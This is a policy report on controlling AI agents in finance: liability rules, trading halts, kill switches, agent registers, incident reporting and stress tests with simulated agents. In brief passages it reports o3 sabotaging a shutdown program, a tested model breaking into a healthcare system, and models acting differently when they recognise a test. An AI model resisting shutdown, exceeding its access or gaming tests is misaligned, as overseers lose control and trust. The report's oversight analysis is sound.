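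Under negligence, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. It would probably still introduce the check, since a court could easily find it unreasonable to skip a precaution that saves twice what it costs. Customers would bear the remaining $100,000. The provider would also have little reason to adopt a better precaution until courts began to expect it. Customers would have to prove what went wrong inside the agent, which is expensive in a dispute over $4,000.

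Compulsory insurance would provide money to pay victims if a small provider went bankrupt, but the law would still have to define when the provider was liable. Insurers could encourage safer agents by charging less to providers that confirm unusual purchases. If insurers could not tell careful providers from careless ones, they would charge both the same, and the careful ones would subsidise the others.

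Shared liability divides the loss among companies that could each have prevented part of it. Britain has used this approach since October 2024 for many bank transfers that fraudsters trick customers into making. The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank each pay half of a refund capped at £85,000 per claim, from which the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. In the flight case, the provider and the fake airline's payment company could share the loss. This would give the payment company a reason to check who its clients are, which neither the customer nor the agent can do well. But because each company bears only part of the loss, each may spend too little on prevention, and they may argue over their shares.

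*SoK* (2026), a review of the security of shopping and payment agents, argues that without clear liability no single party has enough incentive to invest in security. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* suggests that companies allocate losses by contract until liability is clearer. Goodwin points out that large merchants can use such contracts to shift the risk to the provider, but smaller merchants often lack the bargaining power, and consumers have even less.

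In December 2023, Warner and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill that would have made anyone who used an AI model responsible for its compliance with securities law. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act would also have tripled penalties for using AI in market manipulation and fraud, but it would not have covered ordinary purchases, such as a flight. It never left committee and expired in January 2025, when that Congress ended.

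For consumer payments, the best starting point is probably to hold a provider strictly liable when its agent exceeds a limit the customer clearly set. The provider can easily enforce a $400 limit, while the customer would have to watch every purchase. A small deductible would give customers a reason to set sensible limits. A bank that received a signed $400 limit and paid $4,000 anyway should share the loss. A negligence standard is easier to justify between large companies, which can negotiate their own terms and afford to investigate what the agent did.

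## Would trading halts and kill switches work on AI agents?

Liability rules determine who pays after a loss, but securities markets also have controls meant to stop a loss while it is happening, by blocking an order, cancelling a firm's orders or pausing the whole market. Regulators and exchanges designed these controls for people and ordinary algorithms, often after an expensive failure.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

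Knight Capital was one of the biggest traders of US shares and handled orders for many retail brokers. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm explains what happened.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code to join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August, but a technician failed to copy it to one server. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the installation. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new programme's orders carried a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

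Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's full order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the software, and it never retested Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept buying and selling long after customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

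Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started to malfunction too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight instead relied on people watching a screen, and had no adequate written plan for such a failure. It paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

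Knight's engineers misdiagnosed the Power Peg fault under pressure, and an AI agent's behaviour would probably be harder to diagnose. But a limit on the account, the control Knight lacked, would have worked without a diagnosis because it didn't depend on what was sending the orders.

### The controls that markets already have

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so an AI agent that trades through a US broker already faces limits it cannot change. However, an agent with accounts at five brokers has separate limits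 at each one.

Kill switches cancel orders that have already reached the market. Under standards that accompany MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its open orders at every trading venue immediately. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges must have their own kill switch in case a firm cannot cancel its orders. In the US, the CFTC proposed requiring kill switches for automated futures trading in 2015 but withdrew the plan in 2020 in favour of broader principles, though many American exchanges offer them anyway.

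The remaining layers respond to prices and apply to every trader in the share or market, so nobody has to find out who caused a fall.

| US control | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for a single share | The price reaches a limit, usually 5% from its recent average for large companies | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
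| Market-wide halt, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | A 13% fall | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | A 20% fall | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Exchanges carry out these halts automatically under rules the SEC has approved. The SEC can also suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days. It can close an exchange for up to 90 days, but only if the president tells the agency that he or she does not object. The CFTC can order a futures exchange to act in an emergency. In Britain, the FCA can require a venue to suspend trading in a security. The Bank of England supervises clearing houses and payment systems but not stock exchanges, so it would need the FCA's help, or a new power, to stop share trading.

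### What halts did in 2020 and 2016

The US market-wide trading halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, the S&P 500 fell enough to reach the 7% threshold but not the 13% one.

| Date | Start of the halt (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
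| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halt did not end the fall, but it may have slowed it. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own system. Share prices did not reach their low until 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced a much larger set of emergency measures.

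China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell past both levels that day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within the first 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four days of trading.

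After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, leaving investors unable to sell. In the American system, prices had to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, and 13 points to close the market. But Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell, because the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

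### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, and so help to cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an agent has to raise cash by the end of the day. If it sells now, it gets 1% less than the shares seem to be worth. If it waits, it loses nothing unless trading halts, in which case it loses 5%. Waiting has an expected cost of 5% times the probability of a halt, so the agent should sell once it estimates that probability at above 20%. Its sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which may lead other agents with higher thresholds to sell too.

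Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing describe a different mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimists borrow to buy shares and pessimists are more cautious about what they will pay. Optimists can't sell if bad news arrives while the market is closed, so they have to repay their loans before a closure. The pessimists then have to hold more of the shares, which they will do only at a low price. Because everyone can foresee this, the breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile before the market reaches the threshold, and a closure becomes more likely. The model fits China's 7% rule better than a 15-minute pause, because its market stays closed once the breaker is triggered.

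The evidence from real markets is mixed. In a 2003 study of Taiwan, where shares could move only a set percentage each day, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found that prices accelerated strongly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. Arak and Cook found the opposite in a 1997 study of US Treasury bond futures, where prices near the limit tended to turn back slightly. Both studies were of daily price limits, not halts. The two-minute collapse in China looks like a magnet effect, but frightened investors could have caused the same fall without knowing about the threshold.

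None of this evidence comes from markets where language models trade. AI agents could all use the public thresholds to recalculate the chance of a halt every second. A fast agent also has less need to sell early, because it can wait until the market is very close to the threshold and still get out. Agents might therefore start the rush to sell later than people would, but it would be more sudden. An exchange could vary the threshold at random so that nobody knew exactly when to sell, though cautious traders might then sell even earlier.

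### What Breeden and Bailey proposed

Recent interest in a kill switch for AI trading began with Breeden's speech on 30 June. Breeden said the Bank of England's joint simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank could help show whether markets need guardrails, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, to "limit or stop trading market-wide" when faulty AI causes a crash. The simulations could also explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

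Breeden was raising a research question, but some of the coverage made it sound closer to policy. Seers (2026) listed circuit breakers and kill switches among the measures "under consideration", and Computer Weekly also reported that the organisations were considering whether markets needed them. Breeden did not say in the speech what would set off a kill switch, who would operate it or which traders it would stop.

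Governor Andrew Bailey's article, which the Bank published on 30 September, addresses a broader problem than trading. The passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) concern advanced models that improve themselves, although *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) uses the phrase "kill switch" in its headline. Bailey wanted "rigorous model testing" before and after a model's release, so that "intervention is both possible and effective". A more formal regulatory framework might follow, but Bailey did not think it was the right place to start.

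*Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) describes the article as a call for an agreed way to test self-improving models and intervene in them. It appeared a week after OpenAI paused testing of a model that had broken into Australia's public healthcare system. Intervening could include using a kill switch, but it could also mean delaying a model's release.

Members of Britain's House of Lords called for a kill switch on powerful AI systems in early September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government had rejected such calls by the middle of the month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). That debate was about AI in general, so the rejection does not rule out a kill switch for financial markets.

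The Bank of England takes advice from an AI consortium that it runs with the FCA, with members from banks, technology companies and universities. In February, members discussed whether agents might act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers to work as intended, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some also worried that a kill switch could shut down a system that payments depend on. Others asked whether AI trading posed any new risk compared with ordinary algorithms, although members noted that AI systems are less predictable and may operate on a larger scale.

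### Could a switch stop only the AI?

To switch off AI trading, an exchange has to know which orders come from AI. Exchanges in the EU must be able to identify which orders come from algorithms and which algorithm generated each one. CME, the largest US futures exchange, requires a tag that shows whether a person or an automated system entered an order. Neither requirement distinguishes an AI agent from a simple program that follows fixed rules.

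A new label for orders from AI agents would be difficult to define. Suppose an agent decides to sell $50 million of shares, a trader glances at the plan and approves it, and an ordinary algorithm sends the orders. The AI made the important decision, but the exchange sees only an ordinary algorithm supervised by a human. If labelled orders might be cancelled in a crisis, firms would have a reason to add a quick human approval and leave the label off. Regulators could check firms' records afterwards, but a kill switch would need correct labels during the crisis.

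Even with perfect labels, turning off the AI could make a fall worse, because some agents may be buying. The two markets below use the earlier feedback example, in which every $10 billion of net sales lowers the market by 1%. They differ only in who does the selling. In both, for every 1% fall, traders sell a total of $8 billion and AI agents looking for bargains buy $4 billion.

| | Market A | Market B |
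|---|---|---|
| AI agents sell, per 1% fall | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Other traders sell, per 1% fall | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| AI agents buy, per 1% fall | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Total fall after a 1% shock, with AI on | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Total fall after a 1% shock, with AI off | 2.5% | 1.25% |

With the AI on, prices and total trading volume behave identically in the two markets, so an official who sees only those cannot tell which market this is. The kill switch helps in market B but makes the fall in prices about 50% larger in market A. The exchange could try to stop only the agents that are selling, but an agent may buy one share and sell another in the same second. A ban on selling would also trap investors who need cash. A halt for everybody works without knowing which market this is, because it stops both people and AI from buying or selling.

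### Half-finished trades and markets that never close

A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not undo completed trades. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of shares after its servers stopped.

The danger of a kill switch is that it may stop an agent halfway through a trade. For example, an agent might be set to buy $200 million of bank shares and sell $200 million of index futures at the same time, to offset its exposure to the whole market. If the switch stops the agent after it buys the shares but before it sells the futures, and the market then falls 5%, its owner loses about $10 million that the futures would have covered. If this happened to a thousand agents, their owners could face large losses, and the owners' lenders might demand cash.

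Something similar happened to people and ordinary algorithms on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Some traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. They could not do so safely when either the fund or its shares might stop trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

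A better switch would block new positions but let an agent reduce the ones it has. Futures exchanges have imposed this rule on human traders. In January 1980, as the Hunt brothers tried to corner the silver market, New York's COMEX exchange restricted silver trading to orders that closed existing positions. Silver fell from nearly $50 an ounce that month to less than $11 in late March, though higher interest rates and lenders' demands for cash also played a part. The rule stops traders from adding to their bets, but it can leave a market with many sellers and few buyers. It also requires someone to know the agent's whole position. An exchange that sees only the sale of futures might block it as a new bet, even when the sale would reduce the agent's overall risk.

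Cryptocurrency markets have no closing time and no trading halt that covers every exchange. On Friday 10 October 2025, a US threat of new tariffs on China set off a crash in crypto prices after American stock exchanges had closed for the weekend. Within a day, crypto exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had financed with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass. One exchange can stop trading on its own platform, but agents can move to another, or to a smart contract that has no operator to halt it. A kill switch that covered only shares might spread the selling to other markets, because agents that needed cash would sell whatever was still trading.

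The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record one member's suggestion that agents could drive customers' behaviour at scale, which would call for stronger controls, including kill switches. If thousands of agents are withdrawing deposits from a bank because of a false rumour, a switch could give the bank time to respond. But it could also interrupt the agents' other tasks, such as paying their users' rent, and a customer whose agent suddenly stops may assume the bank has failed.

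### False alarms

A kill switch for AI agents that is triggered by a large fall in prices adds little to existing trading halts. To act earlier, it has to detect a dangerous AI failure from trading patterns, and such failures are likely to be rare.

Suppose a dangerous failure happens on one trading day in 1,000, about once every four years. A very good detector might catch 99% of these failures and raise a false alarm on only 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 trading days, it would still give about ten false alarms and one correct one.

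A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but would miss more real failures, or detect them later. If a person has to confirm each alarm, the market may have collapsed before they decide. False alarms also do harm beyond the lost trading. Traders might start to leave the market whenever they expected a halt, as in the magnet effect, and an attacker who had bet on prices falling could try to set off the alarm.

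Existing controls sometimes misfire too, even though their triggers are much simpler. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes price bands paused trading in about 40 stocks listed in New York. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have fallen by more than 99%. The exchange later cancelled the faulty trades. Exchanges can correct an error in 40 stocks the same afternoon, but a mistaken halt of all AI trading would affect thousands of stocks and could cause real losses on half-finished trades.

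### An agent that does not stop

Some kill switches work by telling an agent to stop, which may not be enough. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow a shutdown, but the model sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. The model is now well out of date and the test didn't involve trading, but a safe kill switch shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

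An exchange can cancel an AI agent's orders, and a broker can refuse new ones, without the agent's cooperation. In June, the Bank of England's consortium discussed "execution boundaries", controls that keep a model's reasoning separate from the ordinary software that carries out its decisions. If that software refuses to send an order, no argument the model generates will change the result. These controls fail if the agent has another way into the market, such as a second broker.

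A more drastic option is to cut the agent off from money. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog, argues that withdrawing access to networks such as Visa and SWIFT could work as a kill switch for agents that depend on them. It suggests a two-tier financial system that would restrict agents' financial freedom but not people's. Enforcement would only have to be strict enough to make misconduct difficult.

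Blocking an agent's payments would work well if the agent uses a bank account, but it would be slow, because share orders do not pass through a payment network and the money for a trade moves later. It would work badly on an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency, for the reasons given earlier. It also depends on telling agents from people, which is no easier for a payment network than for a stock exchange.

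### Slowing agents down instead

Regulators could act earlier and less abruptly, for example by limiting trading speed. EU exchanges already have to limit how many orders each member can send per second. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim went further, proposing to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second, so that being slightly faster than everyone else would be worth little.

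A delay of a tenth of a second would not give a person time to think, but a longer delay could bring more buyers into the market. In the earlier example of fast sellers and slow buyers, the market fell 5% because agents sold within a minute while bargain hunters needed an hour. If the agents had to spread their sales over that hour, the fall would be closer to 2%. However, honest investors would also have to wait, and may get a worse price if there is real bad news. A limit on the number of orders does not help against agents that each send one very large order.

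Position limits restrict how much an agent can hold instead of how fast it can trade. Suppose 100 funds each let their agents hold $1 billion of shares, and a regulator wants to halve that. If the new limit takes effect at once, the funds have to sell $50 billion. If each $10 billion of sales lowers the market by 1%, that would cause a 5% fall even before other traders react. Spreading the sales over 20 trading days reduces them to $2.5 billion a day, or a fall of about 0.25% a day, but the total fall is the same unless new investors use the extra time to buy. Other traders can also read the timetable and sell first.

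Gradual limits are therefore better suited to the months before a crisis than to the crisis. A regulator that saw agents building up similar positions could restrict new purchases without forcing anyone to sell. Such limits might also help with the slower problem the consortium described in June, in which related errors spread gradually and become visible only when someone compares firms. Prices might not move enough to trigger a halt until the problem was already large.

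| Measure | Stops a runaway agent at one firm? | Stops many agents selling together? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced account limit | Yes, within seconds | Only by limiting each agent's share | May block legitimate trades |
| Market-wide halt | Too late for the firm | Pauses them for a few minutes | Possible rush before the halt |
| AI-only kill switch | Yes, if it recognises the agent | Yes, but stops AI buyers too | Labels, false alarms and half-finished trades |
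| Speed limit | Slows it down | Gives buyers more time | Delays honest traders |
| Gradual position limit | No | Reduces what they have left to sell | Too slow for a crash |

Enforced account limits have the strongest case, because they could have prevented losses like Knight's and don't depend on recognising AI. When many firms are selling and nobody knows why, pausing all trading is safer than using an AI-only switch, which might remove the buyers. An AI-only switch makes most sense when investigators have already traced a fault to one model, such as a bad update. Regulators could then tell firms using that version to stop opening new positions but let them finish their hedges, provided the firms know which version they are running.

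## How can regulators watch and test a system full of agents?

Account limits and trading halts apply to one firm or one market and usually take effect after something has gone wrong. Regulators would rather notice a problem as it builds, but the signs may be spread across the records of dozens of firms that cannot see each other's agents. Four tools could help regulators see risks across firms: a register of agents, incident reports, stress tests with simulated agents, and direct supervision of suppliers that many firms share.

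### How every agent can pass its test and the market still crash

Suppose, as in the earlier feedback example, that every $10 billion of net sales lowers the market by 1%. A fund's agent sells $100 million of shares for every 1% fall. An examiner who tests this agent alone would pass it, because it stays within its limits and its sales lower the market by only another 0.01%.

If 80 funds have similar agents, they sell a total of $8 billion for every 1% fall, and a 1% shock grows to a 5% fall. With 100 such agents, nothing in the model stops the fall. Testing each agent more carefully would not reveal this, because the examiner needs to know how many similar agents there are and whether they would all sell at once.

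Stephen T told the FSB that fraud may look harmless to each bank when no bank sees all of it. If several banks' systems then freeze accounts at the same time, some payments may not settle.

### What the FSB and the FPC concluded in 2026

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation on 10 June, keeps the four main concerns from the FSB's 2024 work on AI: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. It adds risks specific to agents. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them, and several agents may interact in unexpected ways even if they don't collude. The FSB found little evidence that firms used generative AI for fully autonomous trading.

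The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addresses its 12 practices to individual firms. A firm might log an agent's main steps, list the AI suppliers it depends on, and prepare to switch supplier or do the work by hand. The FSB calls the practices a menu and says they are not an international standard. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB not to let them become prescriptive rules. The final version came out in October (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026).

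A fund could follow all 12 practices and still be one of the 80 that sell together. The FSB asks firms to manage their own dependence on suppliers and suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers for risks to the whole sector. It does not say who should monitor the combined behaviour of all the agents.

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee agreed on 19 November that agents could together destabilise the system even if each did what its firm intended. Consumers' agents could respond to the same news and move deposits or investments faster, leaving banks and authorities less time to react. The committee wants rapid answers on who is liable for agents' actions. It also wants those actions to be traceable, with records of which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. But it made no formal recommendation about agents, and its two outstanding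 recommendations concern pension regulation and mortgages.

Neither the FSB nor the FPC estimates how likely agents are to cause a crisis, or how large one might be. The FSB says that some errors appear only once an agent is in live use and can be very hard to detect in real time. The FPC said only that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, and that the adequacy of safeguards for the whole system still needed to be assessed.

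### A register of agents that trade or pay

The FPC's three items would make a good start for a register. Regulators would also want to know which model and version each agent runs on and what kind of task it does. They would not need each agent's full instructions, which may reveal a fund's strategy.

Financial firms already identify themselves with a 20-character code called a legal entity identifier, and an agent's label could extend that code. Regulators would then need to attach the label to each order or payment. The closest existing model is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US shares and options. In 2012, after the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered exchanges to build it. They did not finish until 2024, when it cost roughly $250 million a year to run.

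With a register, regulators could compare the share of selling done by agents on one model during a sudden price fall with those agents' share of trading on an ordinary day. If they did 60% of the selling but also do 60% of the trading on an ordinary day, that share is not unusual. Without this comparison, regulators might blame the most popular model after every fall.

The register's main weakness is that regulators have to rely on what firms declare, as they do with labels for a kill switch. Wrong labels matter less in a register, since analysts have time to correct them. But no one will register an agent that has no owner, or one that logs in with a customer's password. The register would also be a target for hackers, because it would show which firms a flaw in a given model could affect.

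### Reports of incidents and near misses

A near miss is a failure stopped before it does harm, such as when an agent tries to pay a fraudster but its payment cap blocks the transfer. A useful report of a near miss would give the model version, the agent's permissions, what the agent did, how the firm found out and how long that took.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one about a month later. Whether an incident counts as major depends largely on its size, and one threshold is €100,000 in costs and losses.

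Suppose a model update makes agents at 50 banks pay some invoices twice, and each bank loses €20,000. The losses total €1 million, but no single bank's loss reaches the reporting threshold, so perhaps none has to report it. Each bank fixes its own problem without learning that 49 others had it too. A lower threshold for agents would catch this, but it would also produce many trivial reports to read.

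DORA does not require firms to report near misses. The FSB recommends that firms share near misses and unusual performance through groups that already exchange information about cyberattacks. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Financial regulators could copy this, but they would have to give up some penalties.

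Without such protection, firms have good reason not to report problems, because a report may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. Public databases are a poor substitute for these reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that automatically creates entries from news reports. One entry, the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), records a June speech in which Sarah Breeden warned of harm that had not happened. Counting such entries would show regulators how often officials talk about AI rather than how often it causes harm.

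A faulty model may also affect banks in several countries on the same day, which is an argument for international channels such as the proposed US-China incident warning system.

### Stress tests with simulated agents

Regulators already test how firms affect each other. In the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same severe market shock. The Bank then showed them the combined effect and asked again. The Bank reported in 2024 that some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend to them, a mismatch it could not have found by asking only the funds.

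The Bank cited its newer simulations of trading agents in April when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden also wants supervisors to test disruptions that hit several firms at once, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*. A British industry group keeps a library of scenarios for such exercises. The 2026 edition includes an attacker who uses AI agents to create false staff accounts at a bank, the FSB reports.

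Since the FPC is worried about deposits, a test could look at those. The following design and its results are invented.

The shock begins at 9 a.m. with a false report that a bank has hidden losses on property loans. The bank denies it at 10 a.m. The bank has $40 billion of deposits, can pay out $8 billion (20%) at once, and needs four hours to borrow more from the central bank.

A thousand simulated depositors, 900 households and 100 company treasurers, represent the bank's customers. The treasurers hold most of the uninsured money. Each depositor has an agent with instructions copied from real products, such as "keep my savings safe" or "always leave enough for wages". Every five minutes, each agent decides whether to move money.

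In the first version, half the agents run on the most popular model, 30% on the second most popular and 20% on four others, to match the market. In the second, all the agents use the most popular model. The third uses the original mix, but a bad update makes the most popular model treat the bank's denial as an admission. The fourth has no agents, for comparison, and customers withdraw their money at the speed seen in past bank runs.

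The regulator records how much money leaves within four hours and whether customers also leave two healthy banks that hold similar loans. It runs each version 200 times, because the same agent may decide differently each time.

The regulator decides beforehand that it will act if more than 20% of deposits leave within four hours in over 5% of runs with today's mix of models, but in no more than 5% of runs without agents.

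| Version | Typical outflow in four hours | Runs with an outflow above 20%, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 4% | 0 |
| Agents on today's mix of models | 11% | 24 |
| All agents on the most popular model | 17% | 78 |
| Today's mix, with the bad update | 15% | 61 |

With today's mix, the bank exhausts its cash in 12% of runs, which justifies action. The regulator can then try remedies in the same simulation. It might have the bank arrange its central bank loan in advance, so the money arrives in one hour, or make agents ask their customers before moving more than half of their savings. If a remedy cuts the number of failures to two or three, the regulator has a reason to require it. The third row gives no reason to act today, but it shows what could happen if the popular model replaced its rivals.

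The computing is cheap. The three versions with agents need 28.8 million decisions (3 × 200 × 1,000 × 48), which would cost $288,000 at one cent each. Getting realistic instructions is harder because the companies that provide agents may refuse to share them. Staff time also adds to the cost, as the Bank of England's exercise took almost a year and a half. Agents may change models several times in that period.

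The main weakness of such a test is that simulated agents may not behave like real ones. Language models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and act differently. Regulators could check the simulation against a small real event, such as a day when a popular savings account cut its interest rate. They could also watch real agents on a small scale. The FCA supports firms in testing AI through its AI Live Testing programme, and published lessons from it in *AI in financial services* (2026). But a trial at one firm cannot show what happens when a hundred firms use the same agent.

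### Supervising suppliers that many firms share

The bad update in the simulated test would come from a company that bank supervisors may have no power over. In the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided the AI in 53% of the systems that mattered most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Bank of England and the FCA found in their 2024 survey that the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Models were less concentrated than cloud services, but many models run on the same few clouds.

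To supervise suppliers, regulators first need to know which firms use them and which other suppliers they rely on. DORA makes every financial firm keep a register of its technology contracts, and EU authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. From 18 March 2027, Britain will require more detailed reports on important suppliers. The Bank of England expects these reports to help it find companies whose failure could stop many firms at once.

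Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, designates certain suppliers as "critical third parties", usually on the regulators' advice. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector. The suppliers must test themselves against severe scenarios, report incidents in stages and assess their own compliance, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

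Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have designated a company whose main business is developing AI models.

| List | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| UK, July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| UK, November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| EU, November 2025 | 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services |

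The UK names come from Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, and the EU examples from Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, and all four cloud companies sell access to such models. But British oversight covers only specific systemic services, so designating Google Cloud does not by itself put Google's Gemini models under supervision. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. The government has so far acted only on the cloud part of the request, and expects to keep the list short.

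The US has no public list of this kind. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

Designating the big AI developers would solve only part of the problem, because these regimes focus on resilience, which mainly means keeping a service running and restoring it quickly. A model could stay online and still give a million depositors the same bad advice. The FPC noted that the UK regime would only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI. Regulators could also require suppliers to warn banks before changing a model and to keep the old version available for a few months. But suppliers would have to pay to run old models, and an old version might contain a security flaw.

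Enforcement is also awkward. Under DORA, EU authorities can fine a supplier daily if it refuses to provide information, but their advice on managing risks is not binding. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend using the supplier. If many banks depend on it, the order could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

Somebody also has to pay for the oversight. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the providers pay, they will probably pass some of the cost on to banks.

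### Should rules limit reliance on a single model?

The simplest rule would limit how much each firm relies on any one model. Suppose no bank may run more than half of its important agents on one model, and ten banks respond by splitting their agents between the same two models. Each bank now has a backup, but a fault in either model affects all ten banks. If five banks had used one model and five the other before the rule, a fault would have affected only five banks, but all of their important agents instead of half.

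A regulator could deal with this directly by limiting each model's share of the whole market, for example to 30% of the agents that move deposits. But if the most popular model reached 40%, the regulator would have to choose which banks must stop using it. Some models cheat far more often than others, so the limit could also replace one well-behaved model with several bad ones. Variety doesn't guarantee stability either, as the bubbles in the six-model market showed.

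A better rule would require a tested substitute for any agent that does an essential job. The FSB recommends that firms plan for a substitute, either another supplier or staff. A bank would have to test its agent on two models and repeat the tests when either changed, which might nearly double the cost of testing. Supervisors would still need to look at all the plans together, because if 30 banks name the same backup supplier, it may not have enough computing power if they all need it at once.

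### Should supervisors use agents themselves?

Supervisors' staff cannot read millions of labelled orders, thousands of incident reports and every bank's list of suppliers. Some supervisors already use simpler AI. The European Central Bank's Athena tool, for example, searches and compares supervisory documents.

An agent could also follow up what it finds. If two banks report similar payment errors, it could check whether they share a model, search for the same error at other banks and draft a question to the supplier. The FSB describes a large bank that uses an agent in a similar way to detect fraud. The agent looks for new patterns and proposes rules, and staff approve each rule before it takes effect. It has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, although the agent may not be the only reason.

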